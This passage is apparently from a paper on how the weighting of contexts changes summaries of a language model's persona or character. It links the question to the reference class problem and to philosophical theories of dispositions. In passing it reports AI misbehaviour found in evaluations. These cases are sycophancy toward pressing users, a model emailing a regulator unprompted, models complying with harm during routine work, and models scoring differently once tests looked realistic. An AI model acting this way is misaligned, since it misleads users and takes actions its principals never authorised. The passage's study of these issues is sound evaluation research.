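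Whether a new weighting reverses a comparison between two models depends on how much one model's lead over the other varies across contexts. Two models with small ranges can still swap places if their shares are nearly equal. Two models with large ranges can keep their order, because a change of context that moves both by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged. All five models shifted in the same direction in at least two contexts. Compared with their own averages, they leaned more towards the Global South in video scripts and more towards the North when they answered a bare question.

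### Reversals in published tests

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, provides a clear recent case. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models on 390 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages and presses for agreement or praise. Another model judged whether each conversation contained a sycophantic failure. The researchers ran everything under two system prompts, a baseline and one that told the model to prioritize accuracy. Four of the models had these failure rates:

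| Model | Baseline prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% | 22.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 16.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.8% |

Gemini was the most sycophantic of the eight models under the baseline prompt, but under the accuracy prompt it failed less than half as often as GLM. By the same arithmetic as for models A and B, the two would tie if about 51% of conversations used the accuracy prompt. On this trait, a company that runs the baseline prompt should prefer GLM, and one that tells its model to put accuracy first should prefer Gemini.

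Chance is unlikely to explain this. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated 100 of the baseline scenarios three times with Gemini, GLM and a third model, failure rates varied by 3 to 5 percentage points and the models' ranking stayed the same. Under the accuracy prompt, the confidence intervals for Gemini and GLM don't overlap.

Grok had the lowest sycophancy rate of all eight models under both prompts, so it ranks first however the two are weighted. But the researchers also scored sycophancy in 110 other scenarios, written to test whether models acknowledge users' feelings. With the baseline prompt, Grok failed in 24.5% of these and GPT-6-Astra in 14.5%. A ten-point gap is borderline for a sample of that size. If the gap is real, giving these scenarios enough weight would put GPT-6-Astra ahead of Grok.

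*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) reports another reversal. It measures how far models' answers to World Values Survey questions were from those of people in 13 combinations of country and language. When the prompt mentioned the user's country, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was closer to the human answers than GPT-5.4, with average distances of 0.292 and 0.336. When the prompt asked how a person from that country would answer, GPT-5.4 was closer, as its distance fell to 0.270 while Claude's was 0.293. The second prompt arguably tests knowledge of other people's values, so this is weaker evidence about character than the sycophancy result.

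The choice of weighting can reverse a comparison when models misbehave in different situations. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) made simulated safety tests look more like real use. Scores for concerning behavior rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehavior in the original tests involved drastic steps nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic tests rarely created the situations that triggered those steps. Sonnet more often went along with harm when it was part of routine work, and the realistic tests included such work. Which model seems safer could therefore depend on how common each situation is.

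It is harder to say how often such reversals happen. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models similarly. But for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was often close to zero or negative. Differences in prompts are only part of the reason, because benchmarks with the same label may also measure different things. In this study, a shared answer format predicted agreement between rankings better than a shared concept did.

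Rankings can also be fairly stable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets, most of them harmful, and measured how far bad behavior spread to other subjects. Switching from a widely used set of eight questions to their own set of 3,202 items reversed the order of 21% of the pairs of datasets, but the rankings of the eight models agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88. The models ranged widely, from almost no change to more than half of the largest possible change, and a new set of questions is less likely to reverse a large gap.

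*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the judge's instructions vary and the models' responses stay fixed. The safest and least safe of six models kept their places, while some of the four in the middle swapped. Rankings are more likely to reverse when models score close together, which is common when a developer compares a model with its predecessor. This may partly explain why OpenAI's challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in only 54% of cases, compared with 92% for simulated deployment.

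### Reporting an interval

An evaluator who can't defend one exact weighting may be able to defend a set of weightings, and can then report the lowest and highest shares they give. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, suggest agreeing on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component of an index. Two people who disagree about whether hostile prompts should count for 0.5% or 1% might both accept a range from 0 to 2%.

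Here are two such sets for models A and B. The narrow one covers products like the general assistant, and the wide one also covers the companion app.

| Kind of context | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 80–95% | 20–95% |
| Personal conversations | 3–15% | 3–50% |
| Requested role-play | 1–5% | 1–30% |
| Hostile prompts | 0–2% | 0–2% |

The Helper share is lowest when each kind of context gets its minimum weight and the remaining weight goes to the kinds with the least Helper first, up to their maximums. It is highest when the remaining weight goes to the kinds with the most Helper first.

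| Helper's share | Narrow set | Wide set | All weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.900–0.955 | 0.688–0.955 | 0.40–0.97 |
| Model B | 0.887–0.897 | 0.844–0.897 | 0.80–0.90 |

In the narrow set, model A's lowest share is above model B's highest, so model A is ahead under every weighting. In the wide set, the order depends on the weighting.

One model can lead under every weighting even when the two models' intervals overlap. In the wide set, Rogue's share runs from 0.004 to 0.13 in model A and from 0.0005 to 0.016 in model B, but it is higher in model A under every weighting. The overlap comes from comparing model A in a product with little role-play to model B in a product with a lot. The evaluator should calculate the lead under each weighting and report the interval of those leads.

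A wide set of weightings is easier to agree on but settles fewer comparisons. A customer who has to choose between the models learns little from hearing that Helper's share in model A is between 0.69 and 0.955. As Foster and colleagues note, enlarging the set can reduce but never increase the number of comparisons that hold throughout it. Once the set includes every weighting, the only comparisons left are those where one model dominates the other. A developer can also widen the set until an unwelcome comparison disappears, or narrow it until a welcome one holds. Fixing the set before testing the models would help prevent this.

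The interval also leaves out sampling error, which can be larger in some contexts than in others. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates how the ranking of five models changes with the length of the prompt. For long prompts, the models' ranks become so uncertain that the data no longer determine the order of several of them.

Foster and colleagues also propose a way to report how secure a comparison is without first agreeing on a set. Start from one weighting and replace a fraction ε of it with any other weighting at all. The measure is the largest ε at which the leading model is sure to stay at least level:

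ε = lead / (lead + largest possible lead for the other model)

For the general assistant, model A leads by 0.043, and model B's largest possible lead, on hostile prompts, is 0.40. This gives ε = 0.043 / 0.443, or about 0.10, so model A stays ahead as long as no more than about a tenth of the use changes. With equal weights, model B leads by 0.195 and model A's largest possible lead is 0.07, so ε is about 0.74. Model B would then stay ahead even if nearly three quarters of the weighting were replaced.

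## Is this the reference class problem in another form?

Rogue's share is 0.0125 when model A serves as a general assistant and 0.121 when it runs the companion app, although the model responds to each kind of context in the same way in both. Philosophers of probability have long discussed a similar difficulty, which they call the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases relative to which someone states a probability. For example, a man's chance of dying within the year differs depending on which people he is grouped with.

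### John Smith's chances

The English logician John Venn set out the problem in the nineteenth century with an imaginary man, John Smith. Suppose Smith is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and an insurer wants to know how likely he is to die within the year. The insurer can't observe Smith's own probability of dying, only how often people like him die. But Smith belongs to indefinitely many classes, such as men, men of 50, Englishmen and people with tuberculosis, and each has its own death rate.

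When one class lies inside another, Venn recommended the narrower one because its members resemble Smith more closely. Men of 50 are a better guide to Smith than men in general, who are a better guide than mammals. Venn saw a practical limit to this narrowing, because eventually the class has too few members to give a stable average.

Overlapping classes are harder to choose between. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten consumptives. Both figures apply to Smith, who is English and consumptive, and neither class contains the other. If nobody has counted consumptive English people separately, the two figures don't determine whether Madeira is likely to harm or help him. It might harm almost all consumptive English people or help almost all of them, because they could be the exceptions in either class.

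In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a similar rule, which was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist and to make no judgment if there is no single narrowest class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, objects that this doesn't settle which class to use. Reliability comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much reliability to give up for a closer match, and several classes may be equally good candidates. The rule also makes Smith's probability depend on which statistics people happen to have collected, which seems to have little to do with how ill he is.

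Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, is more sympathetic to Reichenbach and thinks Hájek's doubts depend on peculiarities of Reichenbach's own account. Thorn accepts that the rule needs repairs, including one for overlapping classes, which may still support an estimate. If 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, and a dachshund is both, Thorn finds it reasonable to put its chance of living that long between 40% and 60%.

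### A problem for every useful theory of probability

Hájek's main claim is that the reference class problem arises for all the major theories of probability, not only for frequentism, which defines a probability as a relative frequency within some class.

On the classical theory, a probability is the number of favorable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. It therefore depends on which cases one treats as equally possible, as Bertrand's paradox shows. On the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The hypothesis that Smith will die this year gets one degree of support from his being English and another from his having tuberculosis. On the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce an outcome, and the coming year of Smith's life is an instance of many such set-ups.

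Subjectivists hold that a probability is a person's degree of belief. The most permissive require only that these degrees obey the probability calculus. They avoid the problem, but only because they allow any probability for Smith that fits with the person's other beliefs. Stricter subjectivists also require degrees of belief to match known frequencies, so they must say which class the frequencies should come from.

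Hájek calls the versions that escape the problem "no-theory theories", because they leave it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to make decisions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that replacing propensities with degrees of belief doesn't help with individual cases, and that the real question is which objective considerations should constrain what people believe.

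A change of theory would not help with personas either. One could define Rogue's share as one's degree of belief that model A's next response will come from Rogue, but to arrive at a figure, one would still need some beliefs about what the next context will be.

### Which probabilities come first?

Hájek divides the reference class problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what Smith's probability of dying is, given that each class yields a different figure. The epistemological problem is which figure we should base our beliefs and decisions on.

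Hájek answers the metaphysical problem by arguing that conditional probability is the basic kind. Smith has one probability of dying given that he is an Englishman of 50, and another given that he has consumption. Both can be correct, and there need not also be an unconditional probability that he dies.

Textbooks usually go in the other direction and define conditional probability from unconditional probabilities:

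P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

This definition requires a probability for the condition B, and sometimes B doesn't seem to have one. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that someone tosses it, is 1/2 even if there is no definite probability that anyone will toss it.

Language models fit Hájek's picture unusually well. A model computes probabilities for the response to a context without needing to know how probable the context was. Given a labelling rule and sampling settings, the conditional profile p(k | x) is therefore well defined, but the unconditional persona distribution P(k) is not. (The model can also assign probabilities to prompts, but using those as the weights is a choice like any other.)

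The law of total probability seems to offer a way from one to the other. But it is the formula for the persona distribution again, with the weights m(x) written as probabilities P(x), and the model doesn't supply those. One could take them from a product's records, but then the whole sum carries an extra condition:

P(Rogue | companion app) = Σₓ P(x | companion app) · P(Rogue | x)

The last factor doesn't mention the app because the app affects model A only through the context. The result, 0.121, is another conditional probability, which is fine on Hájek's view. The general assistant's 0.0125 and the companion app's 0.121 are compatible, just as Smith's death rate as an Englishman is compatible with his death rate as a consumptive.

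That deals with the metaphysical problem, but Hájek concedes that the epistemological one remains. An insurer who knows all of Smith's conditional probabilities still has to quote a single price. The usual advice is to take account of everything relevant that one knows. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives an example of someone who didn't. The historian John Hope Franklin was one of the few black members of a Washington club where most of the attendants were black. A white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. She had treated race as the relevant class, although she could have gone by the uniforms that all the attendants wore.

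The advice works for predicting a single response from model A. Someone who can see that the prompt is hostile should expect Rogue with probability 0.50, while someone who knows only that the response will come from the companion app should use 0.121. But a question about model A's character isn't about any particular response. Adding information about the next context improves the forecast for that context but makes it less of a description of the model.

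### One man or a whole population?

The reference class problem starts with one case that could belong to many classes. Someone evaluating a language model has many cases, its responses in different contexts, and wants one description that covers them all. In Venn's example, the model is therefore more like the English as a group than like Smith. Asking what character it has resembles asking how dangerous Madeira is for the English, and the answer depends on which English people go there.

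Venn noticed this too. If a class contains subgroups with different death rates, a figure such as "nine in ten" stays accurate only while the subgroups keep the same proportions. If everyone in the class has the same chance of dying, the proportions don't matter, just as the weighting doesn't matter when all the rows of a conditional profile are the same.

Venn described a kind of feedback in which people respond to the figures and so change the mix in each group. Suppose an insurer charges English people going to Madeira a high premium and consumptives a low one. Once consumptive English people see the tables, they will all apply as consumptives, and the applicants who remain in the English group will die at a higher rate than the tables predicted. A chatbot's users may similarly change what they ask for once they know how it replies.

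Demographers face a problem closer to the weighting problem when they compare death rates between countries. A country with many old people can have a higher overall death rate than a younger country, even if its people are less likely to die at every age. Demographers therefore often apply each country's death rate at each age to the same standard population. The standard is a convention, and if neither country has the lower rate at every age, two standards can rank the countries differently, as two weightings ranked models A and B differently.

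Averaging has one advantage over Smith's problem in that it puts firm limits on the possible answers. Thorn's range of 40% to 60% for dachshunds is reasonable but could be wrong, because dachshunds are only some of the small-breed dogs and only some of the boarhounds. Nearly all of them could live to twelve, or hardly any. A weighted average can't lie outside the figures that go into it, so Rogue's share in model A is between 0 and 0.50 whatever the weights.

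Even if we count every possible context, we still have to choose weights, because the order in which we count them acts as a weighting. Reichenbach's official definition of probability covers infinite classes. As Thorn explains, it identifies a probability with the limit of a relative frequency along an infinite sequence. But this limit depends on the order of the sequence. There are infinitely many possible ordinary requests and infinitely many possible hostile prompts. If we alternate between them, the frequency of Rogue in model A's responses approaches 0.25. If we take nine ordinary requests for every hostile prompt, it approaches 0.05, even though both sequences eventually include every context of both kinds.

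Other summaries also depend on the choice of contexts. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models with each of five persona prompts (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate) and calculated a trust score, its measure of value alignment, for each combination. The prompt explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model explained 21%. *EigenBench* treats the 21% as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That is plausible, but the percentage depends on which prompts were used. If the five prompts had been more similar, the model would probably have explained a larger share.

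### What if the narrowest class has plenty of data?

The analogy is also imperfect because the two cases differ in how much data is available. An insurer can't keep narrowing Smith's class because it eventually runs out of records. Roth and Tolbert point out that if we look for people identical to a customer in every way, we will find none. Including the customer gives a class of one, and Thorn notes that the frequency of deaths in such a class can only be 0 or 1, which doesn't help someone who wants to know the risk in advance.

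An evaluator can run a language model in exactly the same context as often as the budget allows. Because the persona can differ between runs, its frequency in this narrowest reference class can be anything from 0 to 1. If an evaluator runs model A a thousand times on one hostile prompt, the estimate of Rogue's probability, 0.50, will have a margin of error of about three percentage points at 95% confidence. To estimate Smith's chance of surviving the year in the same way, the insurer would have to make a thousand copies of him and count how many were alive at the end of it.

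Reichenbach's rule works better for language models than for people, because the narrowest class is the exact context, evaluators can collect reliable statistics for it, and no overlapping class is equally narrow. Hájek's worry about the tradeoff between reliability and closeness of fit mostly disappears for any context that the evaluator has the resources to test thoroughly.

But Reichenbach's rule gives a separate persona distribution for each context and none for the model as a whole. It provides no way to combine these distributions, because it always selects the more specific one, and a distribution for the whole model is the least specific. Some people would stop there and ascribe character to conversations instead of models. Anyone who wants to describe the model has to go against the rule and combine unlike contexts, and more data about each context won't determine how much weight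 each should get.

Scarcity does return in another form, because nobody can test every context. To predict the response to an untested prompt, an evaluator has to group it with tested ones, and then Smith's problem applies in full. Suppose a user asks model A for legal advice late in a long, friendly conversation. The evaluator has one Flatterer rate for legal questions and another for long conversations, but none for the combination.

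Sometimes the evaluator has a little data on the narrower class. Thorn discusses a rule for this from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. Suppose 25% of Californians have degrees, and all we know about southern Californians is that their rate is between 10% and 40%. Kyburg's rule allows us to use the 25% for a southern Californian, because the vaguer figure doesn't conflict with it. Similarly, if Flatterer's rate is 3% for ordinary requests, and a handful of runs on legal questions shows only that its rate there is between 0% and 15%, the evaluator could use the 3% for legal questions. Thorn argues that the rule is too permissive in some cases, but accepts the basic idea that uninformative statistics about a narrow class shouldn't displace informative ones about a broader class.

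### Finding and correcting bad forecasts

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem becomes more manageable when people make many predictions instead of one. Hospitals, for example, use statistical models to predict which of thousands of patients will need to return. This section calls these models forecasters to distinguish them from language models. Roth and Tolbert describe a procedure called Reconcile, from earlier work by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, that prevents two forecasters from fitting the data equally well while disagreeing about a large share of the patients.

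Their test for a forecaster is whether its average prediction for a class of cases matches the actual rate in that class, to within some tolerance ε. The problem arises at scale if two forecasters pass this test for every class that anyone has checked, yet their predictions differ by more than ε in at least a fraction ε of cases. Reconcile then works as follows:

1. Collect the cases where the two predictions differ by more than ε. Separate those where the first forecaster's prediction is higher from those where it is lower.
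2. Choose whichever group is larger. It contains at least a fraction ε/2 of all cases.
3. Compare the average predictions in this group with the actual rate. The two averages are more than ε apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than ε/2.
4. Correct that forecaster's predictions for the group and start again.

Each correction reduces the forecaster's average squared error by on the order of ε³. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections have to end. When they do, the forecasters differ by more than ε in at most a fraction ε of cases.

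For example, suppose two forecasters predict the rate of Flatterer in the companion app. One ignores context and always predicts 0.186, the correct average for the app. The other uses the rates in model A's table. Both are right about the app as a whole, but their predictions differ by more than the tolerance of 0.05 in every kind of context. The first forecaster's prediction is too low for personal conversations, which make up half the use and have an actual rate of 0.30. It is too high for the other half, where the average rate is 0.072. Correcting both halves changes the predictions to 0.30 and 0.072, which are within 0.05 of the table's rates, so the procedure stops.

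Roth and Tolbert also estimate how many rounds and observations the method needs. Suppose the initial forecasters have an average squared error of at most 0.1, and their final predictions must agree to within 0.05 in 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 observations. The number of observations doesn't depend on how much information the forecasters use about each case, which matters for prompts because a long conversation has many features. An evaluator with access to a product's logs could collect that many responses and use them to improve predictions about contexts that nobody has tested individually.

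Roth and Tolbert's result concerns how often two forecasters can disagree. They don't claim to have solved the problem for a single individual. "How often" has a meaning only relative to a distribution over cases, and they assume one in their definitions. Their procedure, Reconcile, draws its observations from that distribution, uses it to measure how large a group is, and averages the squared error over it. For a language model, the cases are contexts, so anyone who runs the procedure has already chosen how to weight them.

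The choice of weights affects which mistakes Reconcile leaves uncorrected. In the general assistant, role-play and hostile prompts together make up 3% of use. Suppose one forecaster predicts that Rogue never appears, while another uses the table's rates of 0.40 and 0.50 for these two kinds of context. With a tolerance of 0.05, Reconcile would leave both forecasters as they are, because they disagree in only 3% of cases. Their estimates of Rogue's share in the general assistant are 0 and 0.0125. If the four kinds of context were weighted equally, the estimates would be 0 and 0.225.

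A smaller tolerance would help, but hostile prompts are only 0.5% of use, so ε would have to be below 0.005 to rule out a disagreement about all of them. By Roth and Tolbert's formula, reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies the number of observations needed by more than 3,000, to over 100 million. Collecting extra responses to hostile prompts would require far fewer observations, but it means sampling from a different distribution.

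Even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle how to weight contexts. If two evaluators disagreed about how common hostile prompts will be next month, they could check next month's logs to see who was right. But they might agree about the logs and every row of model A's table and still report different Rogue shares. One reports 0.0125 because she thinks contexts should count by how often people use them, while the other reports 0.225 because he thinks each kind of context should count equally. They predict the same probability of Rogue in every context, so Reconcile has no disagreement to resolve, and no number of further responses from model A would be evidence against either of them.

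## How do theories of dispositions decide which conditions count?

People can disagree about a wine glass much as the two evaluators disagree about model A. They might know exactly what every knock or fall would do to it and still argue about whether it is fragile, because one thinks falls onto thick carpet should count and the other doesn't. Fragility is a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would or could do, not just what it is doing now. Many character traits are dispositions too. Philosophers often use irascibility as an example, since an irascible person may be calm at the moment. Any theory of dispositions has to specify which circumstances bear on whether a thing has a given disposition.

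### Would it break if someone struck it?

On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break if someone struck it. The striking is the stimulus condition, and philosophers call the breaking the manifestation.

This analysis already favors some circumstances over others. On the standard account of such conditionals, "it would break if someone struck it" is true if the glass breaks in every possible situation where someone strikes it and everything else is as close as possible to the actual situation. Whether the glass counts as fragile therefore depends partly on its actual surroundings, and philosophers have used this dependence to construct three kinds of counterexample to the analysis.

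A fink gives a thing a disposition, or takes one away, just when the stimulus arrives. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits the idea to C. B. Martin and imagines a sorcerer who will cast a spell to toughen a fragile glass the moment anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck. A mask leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing. The usual example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a fragile glass surrounded by packing material. A mimic makes a thing behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Lewis describes a Hater of Styrofoam who, on hearing someone strike a styrofoam dish, comes and tears it apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but few people would call it fragile.

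Software around a language model can work in all three ways. A company might load a safer set of parameters whenever it detects a hostile prompt (a fink), delete Rogue's replies before users see them (a mask), or add a compliment to every reply, so that the model seems to flatter people (a mimic). Each would give users a misleading impression of model A.

Lewis repairs the analysis by adding the thing's intrinsic properties, which it has regardless of its surroundings. A glass is disposed to break when struck if it has an intrinsic property that would combine with the striking to cause the breaking, provided the glass kept that property long enough. The sorcerer's glass has such a property in its molecular structure, so it is fragile. For model A, the intrinsic property is its parameters. If we hold those fixed and let the response be probabilistic, Lewis's analysis gives one row of the conditional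 profile at a time. For example, model A is disposed to play Rogue with probability 0.50 in response to a hostile prompt, even if the company's software would have swapped the parameters before the model responded.

The repair doesn't help with masks and mimics, because the packed glass keeps its structure when someone strikes it and still doesn't break. Lewis handles these cases by separating the question of what it takes to be disposed to give a certain response to a certain stimulus from the question of which stimulus and response a word like "poison" refers to. We could define a poison as a substance that kills people who swallow it, or as one that kills people who swallow it without the antidote, and Lewis thinks that nothing general about dispositions depends on the choice. The response also has to be specified carefully. Fragile things usually break by a direct and standard process,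 so a Styrofoam dish isn't fragile just because a passer-by who hates Styrofoam would tear it apart when it was struck. But HIV is a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening people's defenses so that other infections kill them.

Lewis's theory therefore covers the separate rows of model A's table. Which rows matter depends on the trait word, and Lewis sets aside that question, which contains the entire weighting problem.

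### Normal conditions

Many philosophers qualify the conditional by saying that a thing is fragile if it would break if someone struck it under normal conditions. This excludes packing, sorcerers and Haters of Styrofoam, but "normal" is hard to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics charge that the qualification empties the analysis of content. If "normal conditions" just means conditions in which nothing stops the thing from breaking, even a steel bar counts as fragile.

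Defining normal conditions as those where nothing interferes with the glass's fragility is circular, because the definition is supposed to help explain fragility. Lewis considers requiring instead that the glass's intrinsic character stay unchanged when someone strikes it. This avoids the circularity but holds too much fixed, since a glass that doesn't bend, compress or vibrate at all can't break.

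The same objection applies to describing a model as honest "under normal conditions". Every model would count as honest if a developer could treat a context as abnormal just because it brings out Rogue.

Sungho Choi has a more informative proposal, described in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. On his account, the ordinary conditions for a disposition are the external conditions that seem ordinary to people who have the concept of that disposition. Nearly everyone has the concept of fragility and regards thick packing as a special precaution. Only some physicists have the concept of superconductivity, so its ordinary conditions are the ones that seem ordinary to them. Choi accepts the surprising consequence that if packing were so widespread that people thought of it as ordinary, a packed glass would not be fragile.

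Choi's proposal avoids the circle by openly letting a group of people choose the conditions, but different groups would choose different conditions for model A. Someone who uses the general assistant at work would probably regard the first two rows of the table as ordinary, and Rogue never appears in those. For users of the companion app, role-play is ordinary too, and Rogue appears there with probability 0.40. For security testers, hostile prompts are ordinary. All these people know what a deceitful character is, so having the concept doesn't single out one group. Even within one group, the proposal only separates ordinary conditions from the rest. Flatterer's probability is 0.03 in ordinary requests and 0.30 in personal conversations, and an office worker who regards both as ordinary still needs weights to combine them.

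### A suitable proportion of cases

Another way to avoid the word "normal" is to describe the circumstances exactly. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, discusses an example in which a fragile thing is one that would break if it fell one metre on Earth, through air of a certain density, onto a surface of a certain hardness. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, object that even a very exact description can count things as fragile when they aren't. They imagine a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot, which they call an Achilles' heel. If the block lands on a particular corner at the right angle and with the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. The description could specify exactly that fall, but the block isn't fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass could survive one particular kind of fall when almost any other would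 smash it, and it would still be fragile.

A single conditional also fails because a disposition can be triggered in many ways. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, points out that a fragile thing may break when a spoon hits it, when a soprano sings at it or when someone moves it to a warmer room. If the conditional names only one stimulus, such as a hammer blow, a glass that breaks in a fall hasn't shown its fragility. If it covers every stimulus under a general heading such as "stress", it is false of many fragile things, because a vase may survive a change of temperature and still be fragile. Striking also comes in degrees, and a vase that breaks under five newtons of force may survive two. Similarly, a model might flatter someone who shares a poem, wants comfort or insists on a wrong answer, and might do so only when the person pushes hard enough.

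Manley and Wasserman therefore consider many circumstances together. They propose that:

A thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases.

Here M is the manifestation, C is the stimulus condition, and a C-case is one specific way for C to happen. The crystal glass breaks in enough of the possible falls to count as fragile, but the block does not. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of possible falls. The proposal also covers dispositions with no particular stimulus. A talkative person may talk when happy or sad, in company or alone, so no specific condition fills the place of C, and the cases can be any situations. The proportion need not be a majority. In Manley and Wasserman's example, Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening but does so on only about a third of evenings.

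This is close to the formula for the persona distribution, which also combines behavior across many circumstances. One difference is that a C-case counts only if the thing would definitely M in it. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every fall. No fall is certain to break it, so on a strict reading it isn't fragile at all. Manley and Wasserman suggest changing "would" to "would probably" where chance is involved, but add that a thing's degree of fragility should also reflect how high the probability is.

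This is a technical worry about rare events for glass, but it is central for language models because nearly every response is a matter of chance. If "would probably" means more than half the time, there is no context in which model A would probably play Rogue or Flatterer. The only persona it is disposed to play is Helper, in ordinary requests and personal conversations. Vetter recommends making each case so specific that it includes the outcome. A case is then a complete possible history, centered on one object at one time, and we count the histories in which the object breaks. For model A, this means counting runs instead of contexts. If Rogue appears in 40% of the runs with role-play requests, those requests contribute 40% of their weight to Rogue, as in the formula for the persona distribution.

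### Comparing infinite sets of cases

A proportion is simple to calculate when there are finitely many cases, but there are infinitely many possible falls. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter repeats Manley and Wasserman's example of a line that runs from 1 to 100 metres. We can pair the points between 1 and 2 metres one to one with the points between 2 and 100, so counting can't show which stretch has more, although the second seems to. But we can compare the stretches by length, and the second is 98 times as long. Length is a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets. A weighting is a measure that assigns the set of all contexts a size of 1.

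The choice of measure matters for falls, as it did for the lengths of conversations. A mug that survives only falls of less than two metres breaks in 99% of falls between 1 and 100 metres if every metre gets equal weight, and in 85% if every doubling of height gets equal weight.

Manley and Wasserman mention two candidates for a general measure. One is the Liouville measure, which physicists use to assign volumes to sets of physical states. The other is the objective probability that a case in the set will occur. They aren't confident that either will work, but they think we can accept some vagueness about dispositions and don't need a single official measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more pessimistic assessment. The measure would have to handle infinite sets and reflect both how close each case is to actuality and what matters in the conversation, and ordinary speakers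 would need some way of knowing it.

Neither physical volume nor objective probability solves the problem for prompts. The nearest equivalent of volume is the number of possible strings, which would give almost all the weight to gibberish. The objective probability of a context is roughly the chance that someone will send it, so using it amounts to deployment weighting. Weighting by probability would also give an odd result for glass. A wine glass in a carpeted room would count as less fragile than an identical one in a tiled kitchen, because it is more likely to land on something soft.

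Vetter prefers to replace the infinite set with a finite one that varies as much as possible in the relevant external circumstances. An example supports this. Ann gets angry whenever someone shouts at her, and only then. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her, politely ask her to wait or fail to bring the dessert she wanted. The two may get angry in about the same proportion of cases, but we would call Betty more irascible. In a varied set, shouting is only one of many kinds of provocation, so Ann's anger counts for less.

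This is much like giving equal weight to every kind of context, and has the same difficulty, because the result depends on which kinds the evaluator counts as different. Vetter doesn't require a unique set, only that reasonable sets give roughly the same results where we have firm intuitions.

### How large is a suitable proportion?

Vetter's main complaint about Manley and Wasserman's proposal is that it doesn't explain "suitable". We have some idea of what "most" means, but a suitable proportion has to be suitable for something. The only obvious purpose is to make the right things count as fragile, and then the proposal can't help us find out which things are fragile.

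The range of proportions is also very wide. If fragility is the disposition to break when dropped, the cases are all falls, and Vetter estimates that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70% of them. If it is the disposition to break in any situation, the cases include a glass's years in a cupboard, and the figure may be under 1%. Both figures could be true of the same glass. If one situation in a hundred is a fall, and the glass breaks in 70% of falls and never otherwise, it breaks in 0.7% of all situations. But if a suitable proportion can be anything from almost none to almost all, we learn very little when told that a thing manifests its disposition in a suitable proportion of cases.

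Model A has the same two kinds of figure. Rogue's probability is 0.50 when someone sends a hostile prompt, and 0.0125 across everything that people send to the general assistant. A persona distribution gives these probabilities without setting a threshold, so it can leave open whether 0.0125 is enough to make a model deceitful. Anyone who wants to sum up the distribution in a word, as people usually do when they talk about character, still has to decide.

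### Can it break, and how easily?

Vetter instead drops the stimulus and treats dispositions as a kind of possibility. The Oxford English Dictionary defines "soluble" as capable of being dissolved and "fragile" as liable to break, without any "if". Words for dispositions often end in "-able" or "-ible", which roughly mean "can". On Vetter's view, fragility is simply the disposition to break, and a fragile thing is one that can break easily.

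One way to understand "easily" is that a thing can easily break if it breaks in at least one situation close enough to normal. Vetter rejects this because of the concrete block. Landing on its weak corner might be as normal as any other fall, and the block would then count as fragile because of that one situation. Vetter therefore also uses proportions, but with a low threshold. A fragile thing breaks in a few of all possible cases, and in more of them than sturdier things do.

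An object is breakable if it breaks in at least one possible case, so even the concrete block is breakable. If a steel bridge collapses, we learn that it was breakable, but we can't infer that it was fragile.

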